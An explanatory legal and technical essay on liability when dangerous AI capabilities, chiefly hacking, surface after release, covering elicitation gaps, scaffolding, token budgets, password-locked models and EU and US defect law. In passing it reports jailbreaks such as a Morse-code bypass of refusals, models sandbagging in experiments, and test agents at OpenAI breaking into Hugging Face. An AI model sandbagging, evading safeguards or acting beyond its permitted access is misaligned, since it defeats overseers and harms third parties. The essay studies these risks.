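# Dangerous capabilities found after an AI model's release: the development risks defence and the duties to warn, patch and withdraw

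## How a released model can turn out to be more dangerous than anyone knew

Developers of general-purpose AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release but sometimes miss one. If that ability later causes harm, the developer may argue that nobody could have found it in time. Makers of medicines and machinery have long said the same. European product liability law accepts this argument, known as the development risks defence, if the producer proves that the state of knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. American courts similarly judge a product by what people could know or do when it was sold. Drug makers must also keep looking for side effects after approval. How such rules would apply to an AI model depends on what was discovered after its release.

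Suppose a developer finishes a language model in January. Its staff test whether the model can break into practice computers. It solves the easy exercises and fails the rest, so the staff conclude that it gives attackers no serious help, and the company releases it. In September an outside researcher publishes a small program that connects the model to a debugger (a tool for watching software run step by step), checks each attempt, and makes the model try again with notes on what went wrong. With this program, the January model produces working attacks on software that thousands of organisations use. A few weeks later a criminal gang uses the same method to lock the computers of a hospital that has never used the model.

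### Why a test cannot clear a model

The model the developer released in January was essentially a very long list of numbers. A language model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Large models have billions or trillions of weights. To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers, passes them through the layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets the weights. The computer predicts parts of existing material, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, over billions of examples or more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes the later stages, in which developers train the model further to shape its behaviour,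 then build it into a larger system with filters, web access and other software.

No programmer wrote down the model's abilities, so there is no list of them to check, and researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. The weights don't change unless somebody trains the model again, so the September model in the example has the same weights as the January model.

People learn what a model can do by trying it, and the methods they use are called elicitation. A tester can reword the request or ask the model to write out its reasoning. The tester can also connect the model to tools, wrap it in a program that plans and retries (scaffolding), let it use more computing power on each answer, or train it further on examples of the task. A latent capability is one the model already had at release but that no test had yet brought out.

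A success in such a test proves that the model can do tasks of the same sort, but a failure can have several causes. The model may lack the skill, or the testers may have phrased the task badly, withheld a tool, stopped the run too early, or met a trained refusal. In some experiments, models have scored below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can set a lower bound on capability but never an upper one, because there is no principled way to tell whether the testers got the best out of the model. It cites a real case similar to the invented one: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a published test, and 71% at the first attempt once another team had built better scaffolding. A small computing budget can also hide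 a model's ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual practice to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

Developers know that testing can miss some of a model's capabilities. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". That statement could matter in court, because a company that has written it would struggle to claim surprise that its model had some further capability. It may still argue that nobody could have predicted which one.

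A test that finds no dangerous capability is still some evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse by people, testers need only outdo the attackers, not find everything a model could ever do. A developer's staff can test a version without trained refusals and retrain it for the task, which outsiders usually cannot do. If the staff still fail, an amateur probably will too. But that comparison holds only for the day of the test. The gang in the example has the methods available in September, and if the weights are public, it also has the same access to the model as the developer.

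### Four events that look alike

When a dangerous capability is reported as "discovered after release", any of four things may have happened. A court would need to know which, because the developer's defence depends on whether the capability existed on the day of release and whether anyone could have found it then.

The example, as described, involves eliciting a latent capability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives an early instance of this, which it calls "capability overhang". GPT-3, another OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better on some problems when prompted to write out its intermediate steps. The model had the capability at release, but the method for eliciting it had not yet been developed. Any dispute would be about how difficult the method was to find in January and whether a diligent tester would have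 found it.

Suppose instead that the January tests did show the model writing working attacks, and the company added safeguards to stop users from reaching this capability, such as trained refusals or a filter on requests and answers. In that case, the technique the researcher publishes in September is a jailbreak, meaning it gets past a safeguard. A jailbreak exposes a capability the model already has, and here the developer knew about that capability from the start. If the gap was in the trained refusals, it also dates from January, because they are part of the weights. But a filter runs beside the model, and the company may have introduced the gap by altering it in June.

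A jailbreak is easy to mistake for the discovery of a capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, illustrates unexpected findings after release with a system that gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code. The system already had the knowledge, but its refusals did not extend to Morse code. The developer could say that this particular trick was new, but it would have trouble saying that of jailbreaks in general. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

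In other cases somebody adds a capability after release. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as tool use, scaffolding and picking the best of several answers. Most of them raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. Either an outsider or the developer may add the capability. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, imagine a company that adds one without changing the model's weights, by raising the number of requests its customers may send per hour. Programs that used to hit the limit several minutes into each hour and stop can now keep running on their own, and somebody uses them in a campaign to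 destabilise a small country's government.

Techniques for adding a capability are largely the same as techniques for eliciting one. A workable test for telling the two apart is whether the September method would have succeeded on the model in January with the means people had then. If the method needed only an ordinary debugger and some patience, the capability was latent. If it needed a tool that nobody had yet built, or training on a new collection of attack code, somebody added the capability later, and at release the model was only capable of acquiring it. Further training is hard to classify. Training on a few dozen examples more plausibly uncovers a skill than teaches it, and months of training on new material plainly teach it, but there is no obvious point where uncovering becomes teaching.

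Finally, a model can become more dangerous because the world changes while the model stays the same. If hospitals connect old equipment to the internet over the summer, a modest hacking skill that could do little harm in January might be able to stop an operating theatre in September. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a changed environment can alter a model's risk considerably even if its capabilities stay the same. The capability existed at release, and perhaps everyone knew of it, but the danger did not exist yet. Change can also reduce danger. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company at first gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.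 Once several rival models can do the same thing, each also carries less added risk, meaning risk beyond what other available tools already allow.

Real incidents may combine these events. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company's filters work for six months, until the weights of a different company's model leak and people use that model to devise attacks on the filters. A court would have to separate the change in the world from the safeguard failure it caused before it could say what anyone might have discovered on the day of release.

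### What the developer can still do

How much the developer can do in September depends on how it released the model. In a closed release, the model runs on computers that the developer controls or contracts for, and users reach it over a network. The developer can watch how people use it and change it for everyone at once. O'Brien and colleagues rank the options by severity. The mildest are blocking particular users and capping the number of requests, followed by filtering answers, removing tools and forbidding certain uses, and the most severe is shutting the model down. The developer could also have tested the model again in any month since January.

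In an open-weight release the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can copy, run and alter them. Tse and colleagues call this one-directional, because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release. The developer can no longer see what people do with the copies, and if it publishes a corrected version, that helps only where users choose to install it. Websites that host models can still take one down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, though determined ones will find a copy elsewhere. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so fewer people can run or retrain them. But O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme, because the restrictions they propose would be largely unenforceable.

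A developer therefore has to do most of the useful safety work on an open model before publishing it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it was about to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A developer can also release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, saying that its Chinese developer, Z.AI, let vetted security partners examine it first and released the weights last. Fasano and colleagues describe the same model as released "without meaningful safeguards" and report that simple techniques got past its refusals between 64% and 100% of the time. Both accounts involve an interested party, since Z.AI co-wrote the first and Anthropic, a competitor, published the second. The two accounts are compatible, because staging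 determines who gets a model first but doesn't keep its safeguards in place once everyone has it.

### Warning, patching and withdrawal

Once someone has found the danger, the three remedies are warning, patching and withdrawal. Warning means telling people about the danger, which American law sometimes requires sellers to do when they learn of it after the sale. Patching means changing the model or the software around it to reduce the danger, for instance by adding a filter or training the model further. Withdrawal means ending the supply of the model or access to it. A recall, which also tries to retrieve copies already supplied, is unnecessary for a closed model and nearly impossible for published weights.

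Product law developed largely around buyers and users, such as patients and drivers. The most likely victim of a model's hacking ability is a stranger such as the hospital, which agreed to no terms of service and would never have seen a notice addressed to users. The gang would see that notice, and a warning detailed enough to help defenders may also teach attackers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* urges caution about sharing elicitation techniques for that reason. Strangers are already suffering this kind of harm. After AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, an expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* said that what happens inside such companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them". Bengio and colleagues treat harm to third parties as a market failure, because a company that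 does not pay for the harm has less reason to spend money on preventing it. Liability is one way to make the company pay.

If the hospital sues, the court must first decide whether an ability to help computer criminals is a defect, meaning a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect, when the model only did what its users asked. If it is, the court must decide whether anyone could have discovered the defect in January, and whether "anyone" means the developer's own staff or the best-equipped laboratory in the world. The developer also ran the model on its own machines all summer and could have examined it again, which may count against it. In the few weeks between the researcher's publication and the gang's attack, the developer might have had a duty to publish a warning, add a filter or shut the model down, but it is unclear how much of this could be expected if other people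 had had copies of the weights since January. A developer that is liable for what it knows may also prefer not to look for dangerous capabilities.

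## What testing before release misses

Whether anyone could have found the January model's hacking ability before September depends partly on how much tests of this kind usually miss. Since 2023 researchers have measured this by testing a model in the ordinary way, testing it again with more effort to draw out its abilities, and comparing the scores. Many of them call the difference the elicitation gap. It has been large for hacking and hard mathematics, and close to zero in some other fields. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about the test setup unless it includes how the testers elicited the result.

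### Early estimates

To compare techniques that improve different skills, Davidson and colleagues measured each improvement by how much more training computation would achieve the same result. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test when it can use a search engine. If it would need five times as much training computation to reach 60% without one, the search engine has a "compute-equivalent gain" of five. One model they reviewed, Toolformer, had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about 20 times as much computation. Learning to use the tools added about 0.1% to Toolformer's training computation. Putting a few solved examples into the request, which needs no training, gave a gain of more than 26 on one language test. Having a second program rate 100 candidate answers gave a similar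 gain in mathematics, but each answer took about 200 times as much computation to produce.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers, ran no experiments, and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as useful in general as one trained with 20 times the computation. Developers had already built many of these techniques into their products, so an outsider could not get the same gain by adding them again. Davidson and colleagues still thought the gains were large enough to recommend a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at a lower level of capability than the one known to be dangerous.

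MIRI's later paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs roughly 25 times as much computation when it runs to make up the difference, and that extra computation stops raising a finished model's scores after a certain point.

A model may also have a skill but perform badly because of how its developer trained it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created this situation by training models with about seven billion weights to answer well when a request contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, further training on a single good example often recovered most of the skill without the password. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training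 on one kind of problem also improved answers to other kinds. When the team had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, rewarding the model for such answers often worked too.

The recovery was weaker when the examples were often wrong or the model could not imitate them. In one task, explaining mistakes in code, training on good examples never restored the full skill. This would be a serious problem with a skill beyond human ability, because nobody could write the examples. The handicap was also artificial, since researchers knew of only a few natural cases to study. But a developer has the weights and can hire experts to write examples, so it should usually have little trouble finding a skill that training has merely suppressed.

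METR (2024), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measured how much more capability testers could draw out of a model that its developer had already trained well. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and research questions. The raw model, before OpenAI taught it to follow instructions, completed 5% of them. OpenAI's June 2023 version completed 30% with the same simple scaffolding. METR then added tools, rewrote the prompts and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

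METR tentatively concluded that outsiders cannot easily make a well-trained model much more capable, but it had not been able to retrain the model freely, and few of its test tasks were dangerous. In guidelines published the same day, METR (2024) told testers to measure both what a model could already do and what it could do with plausible later improvements. Developers therefore had public guidance by March 2024 on what a thorough test should cover.

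### Larger budgets and better tools

The largest gaps since then have come from letting models work for longer. Testers normally limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, in each attempt. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and the security company Irregular published results from running some of their private hacking tasks with limits 10 to 50 times the usual ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt at the higher limit cost about $10. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely and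 could not separate the model's contribution from the scaffolding's.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, extended the comparison to seven tests and up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They kept their methods simple, raising the token limits, having the model summarise its earlier work when it ran short of space, and letting it submit many answers. On the five tests outside hacking, the average gains over the usual limits were as follows.

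| Test | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

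The margins of error on the two large gains are nearly as wide as the gains, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because testers already set generous limits for them. HealthBench scores rose almost not at all with a limit more than 600 times the usual one, so a low limit does not always understate what a model can do. On a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, though, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

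Models also did better when they learned whether an answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with that information and 9 without it. Someone attacking a computer gets this feedback because the attack either works or fails, but someone following a model's instructions for making a dangerous substance might get none until the end. McFadyen and colleagues scored generously, crediting an attempt if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most tests.

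When a test limits how many tokens a model can use, the first thing it misses is the model's ability to do the hardest tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. AISI measures hacking ability by a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes an expert. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased its estimate for the best models from about two hours to about 14.

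AISI had chosen the lower limit to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledged in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understated what models could do. AISI's longest task at that point took an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation. METR has also been running out of hard tasks. It doubled its number of tasks that take eight hours or longer, but the upper bound of its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central figure (METR, 2026).

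Better tools have sometimes made less difference than people expected. Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned their coding products, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models, and sceptics suspected that METR's plainer scaffolding understated what those models could do. METR (2026) tried both products on its software tasks. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code did better than METR's scaffolding in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex did better in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token limit for Opus 4.5 barely changed the result. METR thinks that both products could do moderately better with more adaptation. Even so, a developer that used competent scaffolding and a generous token limit would have fairly good evidence of what a model could do on such tasks with the tools then available.

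Outside evaluators also may not know how to get the best performance from a model. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.AI, after its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without the developer's own prompt. On one coding test, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in prompts, scaffolding and token limits. Cheating can also make scores too high. CAISI has caught models searching the internet for answers, for instance. On one set of hacking tasks, it could attribute a success to cheating in only 0.3% of the logs, though that figure is a minimum.

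### How a rare success becomes likely

A tester who tries each task a few times will usually miss a rare success, while attackers can keep trying. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a particular system on each attempt. If p is that chance and k is the number of attempts, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. At AISI's average of $10 an attempt, 300 attempts would cost about $3,000. METR makes six attempts at each task in its standard evaluation, and at this success rate all six would fail 94% of the time.

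The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of success in another, but real attempts are not. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An average of 1% could therefore mean that the model always breaks into one system in a hundred and never into the other 99. In that case, 300 attempts on one randomly chosen hospital would have only a 1% chance of success. But a criminal gang may not care which hospital it attacks, and if it tried 300 different ones, its chance of breaking into at least one would again be about 95%.

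Failed attempts can also alert the defenders, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. An attacker can avoid this by practising on a private copy of the software.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack only once. If its true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

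However, ten attempts are too few to establish that rate. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 45% at the 95% confidence level. If the evaluators had stopped after five attempts, they would have had an even chance of seeing no success. The simulation was also easier than a real attack because the model started with network access and faced no active defenders.

### Under-testing and unknown methods

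A developer may miss a capability because it made too little use of existing methods, or because finding the capability required a method that nobody had yet invented. The second is clearly the better excuse, however the law interprets "discoverable".

In most of the recorded cases, the model was under-tested. AISI, Irregular and McFadyen and colleagues got higher scores mainly by letting the same models work for longer, and Greenblatt and colleagues recovered hidden skills with ordinary further training. A large company could afford such tests. Making 300 attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks would cost about $213,000 at $10 an attempt, while Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4. Longer tasks cost far more, and even METR's standard evaluation takes one to two weeks, so testers cannot raise every limit at once. Computation also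 gets cheaper, so a search that is too expensive to justify at first may become routine within months.

A developer can often tell during testing that it is stopping too early. If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the token limit, AISI treats the result as a lower bound. Irregular suggests tracking the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the token limit rises, this figure should fall at first, then climb once the extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail anyway, which gives testers a reason to stop. Records of these measurements could show that a developer kept testing until further effort was no longer worthwhile, but they would count against a developer that stopped while the score was still rising.

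Some developers have left out less expensive steps. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what leading companies had published and found that they rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1. Google's published tests of dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, and a model's refusal to do a task can be mistaken for an inability to do it. Z.AI published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, though it may have run tests. About three weeks after the release, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking.

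Outsiders often cannot check how thoroughly a developer tested its model. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation. Testing may also miss capabilities that nobody thought to test for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

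Clear cases in which the method was unknown at release are rarer. The best example is prompting GPT-3 to reason step by step, which anyone could have done on the day of release if they had thought of it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, on many tests, this technique improves performance as much as increasing the training computation more than nine times, without any further training.

Reasoning models may be another case. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. AISI dates their arrival to late 2024, several months after METR found little left to gain from GPT-4. But this training changes the weights, so it may add an ability instead of uncovering one. The same caution applies to Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found that the model completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, but this was a later version than the one AISI first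 tested.

Other cases fall in between. GPT-4 Turbo exploited far more software flaws with better scaffolding. Scaffolding was already a familiar technique, but this program was new, so whether the method was "known" depends on how broadly one describes it.

The record probably understates the share of unknown methods. Researchers can re-test a model only with the methods they have, and they have more reason to try a new method on the latest models than on those released years before. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that training or scaffolding methods might improve radically after a model's weights become public, so a test that was sound at release would no longer bound the risk.

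The studies from 2026 mostly compare usual test settings with more generous ones. A court would want to compare a developer's private conclusions before release with what other people later got from the same weights, but the studies do not do this. They also concentrate on hacking, software and mathematics, where a model can often check its own work. AISI suspects that extra computation helps less where feedback is slow or unreliable, so these results are a poor guide to how much a test for biological dangers would miss.

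## Is a dangerous capability a defect?

A developer needs the development risks defence only if its model is defective. Defectiveness is a legal judgement about how safe a product should be, so test results alone can't establish it. A model may have a dangerous capability and still be as safe as the law requires.

### The European and American tests

The European test comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so it would cover the January model only if that model were released in 2027 or later. Older products remain under a 1985 directive. The new law expressly treats software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Recital 13 of the adopted text, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), includes AI systems that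 people use over a network as software. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that guide courts in reading the binding articles.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, and the article lists nine:

- the product's presentation and characteristics, including its instructions
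- its reasonably foreseeable use
- any ability to learn or gain new features after release
- the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it
- when it reached the market or, if later, left the manufacturer's control
- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity
- any recall or similar safety measure
- the needs of its intended users
- for a product meant to prevent damage, any failure to do so

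The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what a particular victim expected. A claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that the model may produce harmful answers would not protect the developer. Releasing a better product or an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

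American law varies by state, but many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant must normally identify that alternative. A court then weighs the harm it would have prevented against its cost and any loss of usefulness.

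If nobody could have foreseen a danger, an American claimant may be unable to prove a design defect. In Europe the product may still be defective, and the developer must then prove the development risks defence.

Some American courts instead ask what an ordinary consumer would expect, and California lets claimants use either approach in suitable cases. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case, concerns a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs argue the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

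### The argument for a defect

A claimant could argue that the January model was defective as follows:

1. The public is entitled to expect that a generally available model will not give criminals serious help in attacking hospitals.
2. The model could give such help on the day of its release.
3. No safeguard would reliably have prevented it.
4. The model therefore lacked the safety that the public was entitled to expect, whether or not anyone knew.

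In Europe the conclusion follows from the premises, because liability does not depend on fault. The premises are harder to establish.

The European list of circumstances favours the claimant on whether the model could give such help in January, because the list includes other products that people can be expected to connect to the model, such as an ordinary debugger.

Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm. The passage concerns products that learn or acquire features after release, so it does not seem to cover the later discovery of a capability in the January model, whose weights never changed.

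The premise about public expectations is the easiest to dispute. Few people have a view on how much hacking help a model should be able to give, so a judge would have to decide what they are entitled to expect. Recital 30 supports higher expectations for products that carry an especially high risk, such as life-sustaining medical devices. A claimant could argue that this also applies to a model that might disable a hospital. The developer could reply that a pacemaker's purpose is to keep its user alive, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses.

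The developer could also compare its model to a knife, which is not defective just because it cuts. That comparison is weak because everyone knows that knives cut, while nobody knew that the January model could produce working attacks. It better supports the argument that removing a dangerous skill may also remove a valuable one. Defenders need to find software flaws to fix them, so a model that could not find those flaws would be less useful to them, just as a knife that could not cut would be worthless.

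This objection is stronger in America, where the alternative design has to be reasonable. Moonshot's announcement that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that such a design is possible, but a court would also ask how much ordinary programming ability the model lost. In Europe, recital 30 bases the assessment on safety instead of fitness for use. A court could probably still consider usefulness among "all circumstances", but the claimant would not have to propose a better design.

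A claimant can avoid much of this difficulty by arguing that the defect is the lack of a safeguard. A chainsaw has to cut, but buyers may reasonably expect it to have a chain brake. Similarly, the developer could have kept the model's skill while adding a filter, limiting automated retries or giving the full version only to vetted security firms. It could also have trained the model to refuse requests for working attacks without knowing that the model could produce them. The lack of a safeguard was obvious in January, even if the capability was undiscoverable then.

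It is less clear how good the safeguard had to be, since sophisticated attackers often get past current ones. If no available safeguard would have stopped the gang, an American claimant might have to argue that the developer should have removed the capability or restricted access to the model. A European court could decide that the public was entitled to more safety than the industry could deliver, though it might hesitate to set a standard that made every capable model defective. It would be much easier to argue that a model is defective if its refusals fail when someone writes in Morse code.

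### When the user is a criminal

The gang's crime raises two separate issues: whether the developer had to design the model to guard against it, and whether the crime relieves the developer of liability for an existing defect.

On the design issue, the developer can cite recital 46, which covers use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", because locking a hospital's computers is not lawful. That recital explains a rule of proof under which a court presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use, such as a glass bottle exploding. But "reasonably foreseeable use" is also one of the circumstances in Article 7, and a court might well read the phrase the same way there. Recital 31 extends foreseeable use to some misuse, but its examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of groups such as children.

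These passages weaken the claimant's case but do not defeat it. The article requires courts to consider all the circumstances, of which foreseeable use is only one of many, and recitals cannot override that requirement. The article also lists cybersecurity requirements, which exist largely because criminals attack products, so the directive is not based on the assumption that everyone who affects a product's safety will obey the law.

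Under Article 13 of the European Union directive, the developer of a defective product cannot reduce its liability on the ground that a third party's act also contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a product's cybersecurity vulnerability. Such exploitation is often a crime, so a third party's act does not fall outside the rule merely because it is criminal.

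The example does not quite match the gang's attack, though. A burglar who hacks a smart lock and steals from the house exploits a weakness in the lock, which failed to protect its owner. The gang exploited a weakness in the hospital's software, using the January model as a tool. If the gang first jailbroke the model, it also exploited a weakness in the model's own safeguards, which is closer to the recital's example. Even then, the claimant must first prove that the model was defective. Article 13 preserves liability for an existing defect, and Recital 55 covers criminal misuse of a defective model, but neither makes a model defective merely because a criminal can misuse it.

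The claimant must also prove that the defect caused the damage, but Article 10 presumes causation when the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. Recital 48 mentions the difficulty of explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The developer can rebut either presumption, for instance with records showing that the gang broke into the hospital before using the model.

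American courts commonly ask whether a third party's crime was foreseeable enough for the company to remain responsible. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. It argues that AI companies should likewise remain responsible for misuse of their systems. The analogy suits a company whose poor security lets thieves steal its model's weights. It is less exact for a company that offers a model to the public, because nuclear operators do not give the public access to their reactors.

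### Who can claim, and for what

Even if the hospital proved a defect, it could not recover its own losses under the directive. The right to claim is limited to natural persons and those who take over their rights, such as heirs or insurers, so only some of the losses from an attack on a hospital would be recoverable.

| Loss from the attack | Recoverable under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient's death or injury | Yes |
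| A patient's medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A nurse's ruined laptop, used at home and at work | Yes |
| Destroyed files that the nurse used for work | No |
| A patient's destroyed private files | Yes, but there may be no loss if a free backup exists |
| The hospital's computers and records | No |
| The ransom and the hospital's lost income | No |
| Leaked medical records | No, though data protection law may apply |

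Compensation for physical injury covers losses such as medical expenses and lost income. National law determines how courts calculate it and whether it includes compensation for pain and suffering. A developer cannot exclude this liability in its terms of service, and a member state cannot cap it.

These rules exclude much of the loss from cybercrime, since many of its victims are businesses. A developer would face far larger claims if its model helped someone release a poison than if it helped a gang extort money from a thousand companies. The hospital could still sue under other national laws, but might have to prove negligence. In America a company can generally use product liability law to claim for damage to property other than the product itself, though usually not for purely financial loss. Whether locked files count as damaged property may be disputed.

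### Software as a product in American courts

American claimants must first show that an AI model is a product, because strict product liability applies only to products. The *Restatement* defines these mainly as tangible goods, but includes things such as electricity that are distributed and used similarly. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims that video games, films and internet material had caused a killing. But in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida court accepted that a ride-hailing app was a product, because the plaintiff blamed the app itself for distracting the driver who hit him.

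In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal judge in Florida applied this distinction to a chatbot. A mother had sued after her teenage son died by suicide following conversations with characters on Character.AI, and the judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not from the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the model's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so she assumed that the mother's allegations were true.

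The law professor Eric Goldman rejects the distinction in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that nobody can describe a defect in such an app without discussing what it expresses, and that design choices are themselves expression. He would limit product liability to physical goods. The judge also let the mother argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, the underlying model. Goldman warns that this could make any developer that supplies a model strictly liable for harm from other companies' apps.

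His criticism is persuasive when a conversation causes the harm, because the words themselves hurt the user, but less so for the January model. Once the researcher's program has connected that model to a debugger, its output includes code that breaks into computers, and running that code harms the victim. American courts have sometimes treated code as speech, but a claim about a working attack looks more like the claim against the Lyft app than one about a violent film.

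McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) observe in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that courts are now applying terms from social media litigation, such as "product" and "design choices", to AI. A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

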